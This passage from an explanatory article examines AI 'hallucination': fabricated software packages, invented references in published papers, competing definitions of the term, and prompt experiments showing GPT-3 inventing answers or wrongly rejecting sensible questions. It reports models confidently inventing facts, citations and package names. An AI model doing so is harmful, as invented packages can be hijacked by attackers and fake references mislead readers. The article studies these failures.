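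Larger models were much better than smaller ones at recognising impossible tasks, but the gap was narrower for nonexistent software. When asked about made-up but plausible packages, features and similar items, the smallest models failed 88% of the time and the largest 61%. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on a request that mentioned a fictional package called dotenv-vault-lite, including the largest, which gave installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip. Such answers are dangerous as well as unhelpful, because an attacker can publish harmful code under the invented name.

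The user supplied the false name in these requests, much as Hofstadter and Bender supplied the idea that Egypt had crossed the Golden Gate Bridge. So the 54% figure doesn't show how often models invent software unprompted. Dasu and colleagues also tried 91 similar requests that did have a solution, and only 5% of the responses to those contained invented material.

### Invented references in published papers

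Some researchers who use these models don't remove false references before publishing. GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and in January 2026 it listed 100 false references from 53 of them, about 1.1%. One reference lists "John Smith and Jane Doe" as its authors, and another lists "Firstname Lastname and Others".

GPTZero has a commercial interest in the result. It used the analysis to promote its new citation checker, as The Decoder noted in *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, and another AI conference has hired it to screen submissions. But it published the references with a note on each, so anyone can look them up. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classed 66 of the 100 references as wholly invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Ansari worked alone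 and relied on GPTZero's notes, so this classification is not an independent check.

Ansari also suggests that a model learned one of the false references from an earlier paper that contained it. That earlier paper appears to be a preprint of the NeurIPS paper itself, so the simpler explanation is that its authors carried the mistake over from their own draft.

Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that the NeurIPS board replied that a false reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Authors might, for example, have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. That could explain garbled details, but it less naturally explains a nonexistent paper by John Smith and Jane Doe.

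GPTZero gave no figure for earlier years, and false references existed before ChatGPT. The one to "Heimdallr" appeared in a 2022 paper. Xu and colleagues studied eight conferences, including NeurIPS, and found at least one invalid reference in an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 and in 1.61% of papers from 2025. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nonexistent references in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Most of those papers were from 2025.

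Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references from four large collections of papers. To account for older errors, they measured the share that had no match before language models came into wide use, and attributed any later rise above that level to the models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles, and 1.91% in SSRN, which holds working papers in social science and law. They estimated 146,932 invented references across all four collections in 2025. The method can't identify which references a model invented, and something else could have caused part of the rise, but papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references.

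An audit in the *Lancet*, by a team that again included Topaz, found far fewer. It identified 4,046 fabrications among 97.1 million references in PubMed Central, according to *Let's Use ChatGPT for Research* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice as many in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. The audit's rule for flagging references probably explains much of the gap. Topaz and colleagues describe the fabrications they flagged as nonexistent titles with identifiers that led to unrelated papers, so they could have missed invented references with no identifier.

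## What researchers have meant by "hallucination"

Researchers who count invented references have to decide what qualifies, and the word "hallucination" is too ambiguous to define this. It has had several technical meanings since the 1980s, and the oldest had nothing to do with errors.

### A useful step in image processing

*Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination* (Mjolsness, 1986) proposes a program to clean up images of fingerprints. Sweat pores leave holes in the ridges of a print, and stray marks join one ridge to the next. A computer can easily mistake both for the branch points and ridge endings that distinguish one person's print from another's. Mjolsness planned to build a small neural network that turned random input into clean, fingerprint-like stripes, and then to adjust it so that a noisy print would produce a similar but clean one. He called the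 production of stripes from random input "hallucination", and he did not intend these stripes to match any real person's fingerprint.

In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (1999) used the word for enlarging small pictures of faces, such as those from surveillance cameras. Their program compared each part of a blurred face with the same part of many sharp ones and used the best match to predict the missing detail. In the conference version, Baker and Kanade (2000) combined a few images of 12 by 16 pixels into one of 96 by 128. The result showed eyebrows and lips, although the input contained little evidence of them. They wrote that the "additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated".

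They scored the enlarged faces against the original photographs, and with enough training images their program almost always came closer than a standard method. So they did not use "hallucination" to mean that the pixels were wrong. The program did worse than the standard method on a mixed set of pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, because it had learned only what faces look like.

GPT-3 filled a gap in much the same way with the Dunn and Dunn reference. A roughly correct eyebrow still improves a picture, but an invented article that only resembles a real one is useless to someone who wants to read it. There was an early sign of this problem in the image work. Baker and Kanade expected enlarged pictures to make viewers much more confident about whether they had seen a person before, even though enlarging added no new information.

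Karpathy (2015), then a doctoral student at Stanford, applied the word to text. He trained a small neural network on 96 megabytes of Wikipedia and had it generate articles one character at a time. The sentences were mostly nonsense, but the headings, brackets and links were largely in the right places. One link pointed to a Yahoo address that did not exist, and Karpathy wrote that "the model just hallucinated it". He also used the word for pages of fake algebraic geometry. His usage is very close to the later one for GPT-3, but his network's inventions were less likely to mislead anyone because the text around them was nonsense.

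### Output that the source does not support

Researchers in translation and summarisation, whose programs are supposed to stick to a source text, gave the word a narrower meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this meaning to a 2019 study of machine translation, in which altering the input sentence could make a program produce an unrelated translation. Google researchers had already used the word in much the same way by 2017. Most of the definitions from 2017 to 2020 collected in *AI Hallucinations* (2024) describe fluent text that is unfaithful to the source or adds something the source doesn't contain.

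Researchers call agreement with a supplied text faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality. The early definitions of hallucination were about faithfulness. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gave the most careful one, which counts a summary as hallucinated if it contains at least one stretch of words that the input document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document don't count as hallucinations.

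"On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization" distinguished two kinds of hallucination and illustrated them with summaries of a BBC article. In the article, Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, his main rival is likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan, and Boris Johnson is the current mayor.

- An **intrinsic** hallucination misrepresents information that is in the source. One program's summary began with "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan and the office of mayor are both in the article, but nothing in it suggests that he had held the office.
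- An **extrinsic** hallucination adds information that is not in the source. Another program wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". The name Nigel appears nowhere in the article. The leader of the UK Independence Party (UKIP) at the time was Nigel Farage, which may explain where it came from.

An extrinsic hallucination can be true. A third program gave the year of the election as 2016, which was correct but missing from the article. The BBC journalist's summary also included the year, so by this definition it contained a hallucination too. Maynez and colleagues called such additions "factual hallucinations" and were willing to accept them in summaries, though they acknowledged that researchers disagreed about this. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) uses separate labels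 for factual and non-factual hallucinations.

In practice, few of the added details were true. Maynez and colleagues had three people check each summary of 500 articles, and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. A researcher who found an unsupported detail could therefore usually assume it was false, which probably made it easier to confuse "unsupported" with "false" later.

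In February 2022, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* still defined hallucination in the standard way, as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

### From the source text to the world

This definition does not fit GPT-3 very well. When Kevin Lacker asked it who was president in 1700, it answered William Penn. That was wrong, but it was not unfaithful to any source, because Lacker had not supplied one. The same is true of the references in Sharples's essay.

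Maynez and colleagues had set this kind of writing aside. A program that continues a text has to add material the text doesn't contain, and they wrote that the task "requires the model to hallucinate text". Their paper came out in May 2020, the same month as the GPT-3 paper. In their loose sense of the word, GPT-3 hallucinated all of Sharples's essay, including anything in it that was true.

Many researchers also used "hallucination" for false answers given without a source text. They kept the old definition, unfaithfulness to a source, but broadened "source" to include the whole world, so that any false statement counted as unfaithful. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes how two widely cited surveys from 2023 extended the definition to cover conflicts with "verifiable real-world facts" or "established world knowledge".

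By then, Facebook had already defined the word without reference to a source. In *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021), its 16 July announcement of a chatbot that could search the internet, Facebook AI wrote that GPT-3 and Facebook's own earlier chatbot "infamously hallucinate knowledge", which it explained as confidently stating information that isn't correct.

Facebook AI also complained that both models still placed the American football player Tom Brady on the New England Patriots, although he had since won a championship with another team. It treated this as a separate problem, caused by the models' inability to learn after training. But an outdated answer about Brady is a confident, incorrect statement, so the new definition covers it too.

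The older meaning survived alongside the new one. When Ouyang and colleagues measured "hallucination" in GPT-3 and InstructGPT in 2022, they counted only what the models added to a supplied text. In August that year, Meta, formerly Facebook, released another chatbot with an FAQ page. A commenter on Language Log's *Eliza reborn?* (2022) quoted the page's explanation that "in research" people speak of hallucinations when a bot "confidently says something that is not true", and objected that in humans this is called confabulation. Some researchers did use the word as Meta described, but that was not the standard definition in the survey published six months earlier.

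Meta brought the word to a wider audience on 15 November 2022, when it released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing. Galactica's output came with the warning "Language Models are prone to hallucinate text". When asked to draft a paper about creating avatars, the model attributed a nonexistent paper to a real researcher in the field, much as GPT-3 had done with the Dunns. Meta withdrew Galactica two days after its release, following complaints about offensive and inaccurate output.

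ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, and news organisations, including the *New York Times*, began calling its false answers "hallucinations". The meaning was still widening in May 2023, when OpenAI used the word both for a tendency to invent facts when uncertain and for a model's logical mistakes. This broader use also covered GPT-3's failures at multiplication, which need not involve an invented fact. That year the *Cambridge Dictionary* added a sense of "hallucination" specific to AI.

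### Competing definitions

Mike Caulfield, an expert on checking online information, thinks people use the word too broadly. In September 2025, the programmer Simon Willison quoted him in *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”* as complaining that it "has become nearly worthless in the LLM discourse" (an LLM is a large language model). According to Caulfield, the word first described a strange behaviour in which models made things up with no basis in any known source, and people then began to apply it to any error or imperfect summary. His example was a Google AI answer about a photograph. The answer was wrong because it repeated misinformation from the web, but it summarised its sources correctly.

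His history of the term fits Karpathy's Yahoo link better than translation and summarisation, where an imperfect summary was one of the original examples of hallucination. But his complaint doesn't depend on that history. A user who learns that an answer contains a "hallucination" cannot tell whether to look for a nonexistent paper, a misread document or an unreliable website.

An earlier dispute on Willison's blog concerned the same point. In December 2024, Google's AI overview described a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*, with a plot, directors and a release date. The details came from a website where fans post ideas for films. Willison called this a hallucination, and readers objected that the model had only summarised the pages it was given. He conceded that it was not a classic case, but argued that the search system as a whole had still made false statements. Both sides have a point,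 since a model can summarise its sources correctly and the product can still mislead its users.

Four years after Facebook described hallucination as confident falsehood, Bang and colleagues, some of them at the same company, argued for restoring part of the older meaning by keeping hallucination separate from factuality. They define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or the input. In their revised terms, a hallucination is extrinsic if it conflicts with the training data or has no basis in it, and intrinsic if it contradicts the input or goes beyond it.

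Two of their examples show that a hallucination, in this sense, is different from a false statement. In the first, a user asks a model whose training data ends in September 2023 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it gives the Tokyo Games of 2021. By late 2024 that answer is wrong, but it isn't a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In the second, a user supplies a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" has hallucinated because its answer contradicts the document, even though the Games did take place in Paris.

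The distinction is useful in practice because the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when it lacks information will hallucinate less, but declining doesn't add to its information. A search engine can supply newer facts. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the same distinction in its tests.

The training data is difficult to check. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it, and also ask about things that don't exist, such as a made-up bookshop in Hong Kong called Storyhouse. For GPT-3, even a complete copy of the web crawl would not show which pages the model trained on, because training covered less than half of it. Their rule also accepts support from any part of the training data, however unreliable, so a model that had trained on the *Encanto* fan site could repeat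 the site's plot without hallucinating.

Liu and colleagues take a different approach and try to fit all the definitions into one. Before anyone calls an output a hallucination, they want three things stated:

- the reference world, meaning whatever counts as true for the task, such as a document, a database or the real world
- the part of that world the model can see
- which source takes priority when two sources conflict

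An evaluator then breaks the output into separate claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. The output counts as hallucinated if at least one claim is false.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. A model asked where Holmes lives answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. This answer is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but not if it is the real world. They are right that a claim such as "this method reduces hallucinations by 40%" means little until its author chooses a reference world.

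Liu and colleagues' scheme does not fit the older definitions as neatly as they suggest. The BBC article neither gave the year of the election nor contradicted it, so "2016" should be classed as unknown, which is not a hallucination under their scheme but is one for Maynez and colleagues. Liu and colleagues could avoid this mismatch by treating the article as a complete account of events, as they do in their summarisation example, but then a correct year would count as false.

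The scheme works best in artificial settings where the rules decide every claim. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests a dozen models this way. The leading models were almost always accurate about what they had directly observed, but still made errors about earlier observations and about what would happen next. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real-world questions have no such complete reference, and suggest using a limited one, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia. That would not help with the Dunn and Dunn citation, because Wikipedia doesn't list every journal article, so the 1997 article would be classed as unknown.

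In the newest proposal, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, where "confident" means only that the response expresses no uncertainty. They looked at 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed from these papers, 23 thought that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four thought their own work had done so.

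Kim and colleagues then sort hallucinations into two kinds by asking the same question in about ten other ways. If any version gets the right answer, the original error is a "semantic illusion". If every version gets a confident wrong answer, it is a "confabulation", a narrower use of that word than most. GPT-3's description of Selena Gomez as Canadian would be a semantic illusion, because GPT-3 gave the right nationality when Walter restarted the program and asked again.

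Suppose a model confidently gives a false name for Warren Harding's great-grandfather and never gets it right, but answers "I don't know" to one of the ten rephrasings. Kim and colleagues' test would classify this as uncertainty rather than hallucination, even though someone who asked only once would have seen the name and no sign of doubt. The test also requires a known correct answer, so it can't easily classify an invented reference in an essay, where many real papers would have been suitable.

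Defining hallucination as falsehood has its own problems, even when the facts are known. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, describes a basketball report in which one player leads his team with 18 points and another "added 15 pts". The second player did score 15, but for the opposing team. Reiter would count a statement as a hallucination if it leads readers to believe something untrue, even if it is literally true. He adds that readers would disagree about whether it is false to call a tourist attraction "close" when it is ten kilometres away.

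### Four outputs compared

To show how the main definitions differ, the table applies them to the same four outputs: the invented 1997 article, the correct "2016" that was missing from the BBC article, GPT-3's answer that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis, and a short story a user asked for.

| Output | Unsupported by the input | Unsupported by the training data | False | Invented from nothing |
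|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn and Dunn reference | Does not apply | Almost certainly yes | Yes | Yes |
| "2016" in a summary | Yes | No | No | No |
| Knuckles and arthritis | Does not apply | No | Yes | No |
| Requested short story | Does not apply | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, taken literally |

Bang and colleagues use the first two columns, so they would count "2016" as a hallucination because the summary was supposed to keep to the article. Kim and colleagues' definition largely matches the "False" column, but covers only output that expresses no doubt.

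The Dunn and Dunn reference is the sort of output most people mean by "hallucination", but the definition that was standard when GPT-3 appeared doesn't cover it. The reference was even faithful in a limited way, since it matched the citation GPT-3 had already put in the essay. "Invented from nothing" is also a slight exaggeration, because the Dunns are real and only the paper is invented.

The definitions differ most clearly on the arthritis answer. It is false, and it misleads a patient who believes it, wherever it came from. But it comes from what people write, so it is not a hallucination by the definitions of Bang and colleagues or Caulfield. They would say the same of most of the false answers that TruthfulQA was built to elicit. Bang and colleagues complain that people often mistake TruthfulQA for a test of hallucination when it measures factuality.

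The short story is hard to classify under nearly all of the definitions. Its characters never lived and its events never happened, so taken literally it is both false and invented. It is unclear whether a new story is "inconsistent" with the training data. Liu and colleagues could treat the story itself as the reference world, so that a change in a character's eye colour halfway through would be a hallucination but the character's existence would not.

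A workable definition should not count a requested story as a mistake, so it also has to consider whether the output presents its contents as fact. A reference at the end of an essay does, because it is meant to direct the reader to a real paper. GPT-3's account of the founding of the Cremation Association of North America is harder to classify, because the prompt was a story.

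## How a prompt can call for invention

When a prompt is the opening of a story, as in the cremation example, nobody expects the continuation to be true. Some early users of GPT-3 argued that prompts that look like factual questions can also call for invention. If every question in the text has received a confident answer, another confident answer is the most likely continuation, even when the next question has no answer. By this argument, many of GPT-3's best-known inventions were reasonable continuations of badly chosen prompts.

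Users could test this by changing the prompt and keeping the same model, and several of them did.

### A quiz in which every question has an answer

In July 2020, for *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker used the prompt that OpenAI suggested for question answering. It contained five questions about American life expectancy, presidents and baseball, each with a factual answer written as a full sentence with no sign of doubt. On a web page, this text would look like a quiz with an answer key.

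Lacker then asked how many eyes various things have. GPT-3 correctly answered two for a giraffe and eight for a spider, but it also answered one for the sun and two for Lacker's foot. It answered that there are three bonks in a quoit and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it replied that it did.

The answers about presidents were less random. Besides William Penn for 1700, GPT-3 gave Richard Bennett for 1650, James I for 1620 and Queen Elizabeth I for 1600. Like Penn, each had led a political body connected with America around that time. Someone who had to fill in every blank on a quiz might well do the same. GPT-3 also named the New York Yankees as the winners of the 2021, 2022 and 2023 World Series, which had not yet been played and which the Yankees did not go on to win.

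Lacker concluded that GPT-3 was not quite able to object to a nonsense question or answer "I don't know". But he warned that a different prompt could change its behaviour drastically, and that the default prompt contained no examples of nonsense.

### Allowing another reply

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied on Twitter that the text before the conversation determines how GPT-3 answers. He wrote that GPT-3 was "not trying to be right" but was completing what the AI in the transcript would do. He gave Lacker's prompt an introduction that described a conversation between a human and a brilliant AI, which answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. He also added two nonsense questions with that reply.

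In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Arram Sabeti tried Cammarata's prompt on the question about bonks in a quoit, and GPT-3 now answered "yo be real". The Playground showed that the first token, "yo", had a probability of 35.91%, while the runner-up, "A", had 17.50%. When Sabeti typed the "A" himself, GPT-3 continued, "A quoit has two bonks." The new prompt had made the invented answer less likely than the objection, but still possible. At a temperature of 1, GPT-3 would have started its reply with "A" about once in every six attempts.

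Cammarata told Sabeti that he had not tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so Sabeti ran a larger trial. He wrote 13 examples, five of them nonsense, and set the temperature to zero. He removed each question from the prompt before asking the next, so no answer could influence a later one.

| Type of question | Treated correctly |
|---|---|
| Common factual questions | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated questions | 8 of 10 |
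| Sensible questions about physically impossible things | 6 of 6 |
| Sensible questions nobody could answer | 5 of 10 |
| Nonsense | 14 of 15 |

GPT-3 caught 14 of 15 nonsense questions and recognised 29 of 36 sensible ones. It missed the question of how to calculate the volume of a square, which people do ask in earnest. Most of the sensible questions it misjudged were ones like "What's Larry Page's gmail password?", where an objection is not a bad reply.

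The figures only measure whether GPT-3 objected, and many of its answers were still false. It answered that a person can walk to Mars, that a bulldozer fits inside a breadbox, and that the Yankees won in 2055.

Sabeti's examples also caused errors. When he asked how a computer hard drive works, GPT-3 at first answered "yo be real". He noticed that both of his examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, so he added two sensible ones, about changing a tyre and how a radio works. GPT-3 then answered the hard drive question correctly, and "yo" was no longer among the ten most likely tokens. The table counts this question as a success, so the total with the original prompt would have been 28 of 36.

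Other nonsense examples also led GPT-3 to reject sensible questions. One had mentioned rainbows and Hawaii, and GPT-3 then rejected three questions about rainbows in Hawaii. Another had asked where rocks learn to play piano, and GPT-3 then rejected "Where do people learn to play piano?" Sabeti tried eight sensible questions that resembled his nonsense examples, and GPT-3 answered only two. He left these questions out of his totals.

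GPT-3 was evidently matching some of the words in the examples, but that can't be all it was doing. It rejected questions about the eyes of a foot and the kidneys of a pencil, yet correctly answered questions about the eyes of a chicken and the kidneys of a cow. None of these were in the prompt.

Sabeti concluded from such experiments that if GPT-3 fails at a task, this proves only that the prompt didn't work (*GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, 2020). This is a sensible warning against giving up after one prompt, but taken strictly, it means that no number of failures could count against the model.

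### The dispute over Hofstadter's questions

The argument resumed in June 2022, when Hofstadter published answers that he and David Bender had collected from GPT-3, including a date for Egypt crossing the Golden Gate Bridge. He called the answers "cluelessly clueless", by which he meant that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was writing about.

Within ten days, a user called rictic posted a reply on the online forum LessWrong. Rictic had tested text-davinci-002, a later model with some instruction tuning, using a prompt much like Cammarata's, and had flipped a coin to decide whether each question would be sensible or nonsense. Rictic made only one attempt and published it in full. GPT-3 reliably told the two kinds of question apart.

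In *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2022) asked GPT-3 two of Hofstadter and Bender's questions, with and without a line that allowed it to reply "Nonsense". Without the line, GPT-3 gave 10 hours and 33 minutes as the record for walking across the English Channel and 1978 as the date of the Golden Gate Bridge's second journey across Egypt. Hofstadter and Bender had got 18 hours and 33 minutes and October 2016. With the line, GPT-3 answered "Nonsense" to both questions.

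Sejnowski argued that Hofstadter's results revealed more about his prompt than about GPT-3. He suggested that such a model mirrors its interviewer, giving intelligent answers to an intelligent one. But some of his own results are less impressive than he makes them sound. Another of his prompts asked GPT-3 to explain why a question was nonsense, and GPT-3 then rejected "How tall is an ant?" because ants come in many sizes. Sejnowski counts this as a reasoned response, though the question is sensible and a few millimetres would have been a good answer.

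Ernest Davis, who had tested the 2020 model with Marcus, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. To test this, Davis (2022) wrote strange but meaningful questions. He allowed three replies: the correct answer, "I don't know", and "yo be real" for pure nonsense. He gave an example of each.

GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when Davis asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. The answer is no, since there are nine muses and eight planets. It gave the same reply when asked whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered that it didn't know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, or whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It did distinguish some questions well, answering "I don't know" for the name of the prophet Amos's mother and "yo be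 real" for the name of his pet lobster.

When GPT-3 gave a definite answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis concluded that it could separate the three categories better than chance but was "certainly not reliable". He acknowledged that his test was small, but its results fit Sabeti's finding that GPT-3 tended to reject sensible questions nobody could answer.

Davis also ran some of his questions with rictic's exact prompt, which did not offer "I don't know" as a reply. GPT-3 now gave wrong answers to questions it had previously answered with "I don't know". Davis did not publish those outputs, but this is probably the best evidence in the dispute that a prompt can cause invention, and it comes from one of GPT-3's critics. Similarly, in the discussion under rictic's post, GPT-3 answered the ginkgo question with 40 chromosomes under the original prompt and "don't know" once the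 prompt allowed it.

The replies a prompt allows also affect newer models, and changing them still has drawbacks. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave models pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair could be solved, and the other had a single changed detail that made it physically impossible, such as a load that would already have made the beam collapse. The models had to label each problem "solved" or "cannot solve". When Yang and Wang retested four models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve" and asked them to explain the defect, three rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer of the valid ones.

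### One bad answer leads to another

The writer Gwern Branwen, who had published many experiments with GPT-3, raised another problem with Hofstadter's test. The questions appeared to come from a single session. If so, each answer became part of the prompt for the next question. After GPT-3 gave a date for an absurd journey, it was continuing a text in which absurd questions get precise answers, which made another invention more likely.

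The same effect can make GPT-3 more cautious. When Branwen ran a list of questions in one session, the last five answers all began "There is no record of". Most were reasonable, but the repetition suggests that earlier answers had set the pattern for later ones. This may also have happened in Walter's session, where GPT-3 began to give everyone Justin Bieber's biography.

This can explain why errors accumulate, but not how they start. In Sejnowski's test, the made-up Channel record came directly after a correct answer about the 1992 Olympics in Barcelona. Sabeti removed each question before asking the next, and GPT-3 still gave false answers.

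Self-reinforcement also played a part in the essay on learning styles. The essay already cited a 1997 work, so a matching reference list had to include it. But GPT-3 had first cited that work in response to an ordinary opening phrase.

### How much evidence it takes to call a question nonsense

One commenter on rictic's post tried to work out what the two kinds of test prove. Nonsense questions are rare in GPT-3's training text, so the model should initially assign a very low probability to a question being nonsense. The commenter guessed 1 in 10,000. A prompt that announces nonsense questions might raise this to 1 in 3 before the model has processed the question. The commenter then asked what it would take to reach 80%, at which point "yo be real" would be a natural reply.

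Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the answer. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the question's wording is if the question is nonsense than if it is sensible. An 80% belief that the question is nonsense means odds of 4 to 1. Reaching that from a starting belief of 1 in 3, or odds of 1 to 2, takes evidence with a strength of 4 ÷ ½ = 8. From a starting belief of 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999, it takes a strength of 4 × 9,999 = 39,996.

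| Initial belief that the question is nonsense | Odds | Evidence needed to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 1 to 2 | 8 to 1 |
| 1 in 4 | 1 to 3 | 12 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | about 40,000 to 1 |

With these guesses, the announcement alone shifts the odds as much as evidence of about 5,000 to 1 would. The figure of 1 in 3 is realistic for Sabeti's trial, because five of his 15 examples were nonsense once he had added the two about the tyre and the radio.

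The calculation weakens the case made by GPT-3's defenders. A program can find 8-to-1 evidence without understanding a question. For example, "Obama" and "prime number" rarely appear together in a sensible sentence, and the same is true of "transport" and "Egypt". The commenter thought a programmer could combine hundreds of such tricks and do reasonably well on rictic's test. On a test with almost no nonsense questions, the same tricks would raise too many false alarms to be worth using.

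It also weakens Hofstadter's case. If GPT-3 answers a nonsense question without being warned that some questions may be nonsense, that shows only that its evidence of nonsense was weaker than 40,000 to 1, which is compatible with a fair amount of understanding. A student taking a hard exam on an unfamiliar subject might also try to answer a trick question.

But the question about Egypt crossing a bridge is easy. Anyone who knows what a country is and how wide bridges are has far stronger evidence than 40,000 to 1, so Hofstadter can still argue that GPT-3 lacked this knowledge or failed to use it. Together, the two kinds of test suggest that GPT-3's evidence was between 8 to 1 and 40,000 to 1, which is consistent with both sides' positions.

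GPT-3 may also answer a nonsense question even if it has identified the question as nonsense. It computes the probability of the next token, so its reply depends on how people usually respond to nonsense in similar texts. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to a question being absurd, but writers of texts like this one object to only a tenth of absurd questions and play along with the rest. The probability of an objection is then 0.99 × 0.1, or about 10%. In a text that looks like a quiz, it could be lower still. A silly answer therefore isn't good evidence that the model failed to identify the question as nonsense.

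The commenter's guess of 1 in 10,000 applies to absurd questions, but ordinary mistaken assumptions are much more common. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them rested on a false assumption. At that rate, evidence favoring a false assumption by 12 to 1 would be enough to make one 80% likely, yet the five models in the study answered these questions just as fluently as the sound ones. The rarity of absurd questions is therefore a better excuse for answering the bridge question than for answering one with an ordinary false assumption.

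### What people leave out of their writing

Training text rarely contains nonsense questions, and it sometimes discusses material that the model never receives. Both might encourage a model to invent things. In *'simulator' framing and confusions about LLMs*, Beth Barnes used the second to explain why a model summarized a blog post that wasn't in the prompt. The text missing from a training page may have been in an image, or the software that prepares the training data may have removed it. A model can learn from such pages that people discuss the details of a text even when the text isn't there.

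Barnes gives another example in which the prompt contains commands to download and view a web page, followed by a blank result or an error message. The model describes the page anyway. In ordinary records of such sessions, the page has usually loaded and people go on to discuss it.

A commenter explained why the model might not read the prompt literally. If an article about coffee is followed by a question about what it says about Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books, the correct answer is "nothing". But people hardly ever ask that about an article that doesn't mention Hogwarts, so it may be more likely that part of the article is missing or that the subject has changed. A model that has learned this will tend to supply an answer.

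Barnes expected this kind of error to be easier to fix than a wrong guess about the world. A model can check whether a passage appears in the prompt, but it has no such way to check whether the Dunns published an article in 1997. She argued that copying a quotation from the prompt and inventing one should involve noticeably different computations.

Training text also leaves out most people who have nothing to say about a subject. Stuart Armstrong (2023), in *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating*, asked ChatGPT for reviews of films that don't exist, written in the voices of fictional characters known for their honesty, including Spock from *Star Trek*. The reviews described the films, though an honest character might be expected to admit that he had never heard of them.

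Armstrong's explanation is that people who haven't seen a film rarely reply to questions about it. To take invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people read such a question online and 20 of them have seen the film. Fifteen of those 20 give an opinion, and one of the other 980 writes "never heard of it". Although 98% of the readers haven't seen the film, 15 of the 16 replies give an opinion. A model trained on the replies learns that questions about films get answered. People also seldom ask about films that don't exist, so little in its training would lead it to question whether a film is real.

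He noticed a similar pattern with websites. ChatGPT would not make up details about one imaginary website, but it did when he asked it to compare that site with a second imaginary one. People who write comparisons usually know both things, so the form of the request may have mattered more than whether the sites existed.

The silence of people who don't know an answer can't be the whole explanation. As a commenter on rictic's post objected, people write "I don't know" online all the time. Armstrong was also testing ChatGPT, which had been trained further with human ratings. If the raters preferred "I don't know" to an invented answer, that training should have counteracted the silence in the original text, but it evidently did so only in part.

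### A world where the film exists

Several readers thought ChatGPT had done nothing wrong in writing the film reviews. Spock is fictional, so the request was already set in an imaginary world, where an invented film is no stranger than Spock. One reader compared it to asking for Spock's review of "Warp Drives for Dummies", which anyone would write by making up the book's contents. Another suggested that ChatGPT was imitating a skewed sample of people, those who do have an answer.

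This argument is convincing for Spock's reviews, because someone who asks for a fictional character's review has little reason to object if the film is fictional too. It also partly works for Lacker's presidents, if GPT-3 was continuing a quiz set in a world where the United States had a president in 1600.

But the same defence could be made of any false statement. There is a possible world in which the Dunns wrote their 1997 article, and another in which Amos Nevins was Warren Harding's great-grandfather. Calling the output true in one of these worlds doesn't explain why GPT-3 would write about that world instead of this one, or predict when it will. It also doesn't help the reader, because a student essay is supposed to be about the actual literature. One of the commenters who defended the imaginary-world view conceded that it could be made to fit essentially every case. The related idea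 that a model is playing a role has some of the same problems.

### What the prompt can't explain

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested whether models invent things only in response to leading questions, or also when the question is neutral. They used 62,411 made-up terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They built these from pieces of real terms and names, and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Some prompts asked whether a thing existed. Others assumed that it did and asked what it meant, or when and where it originated.

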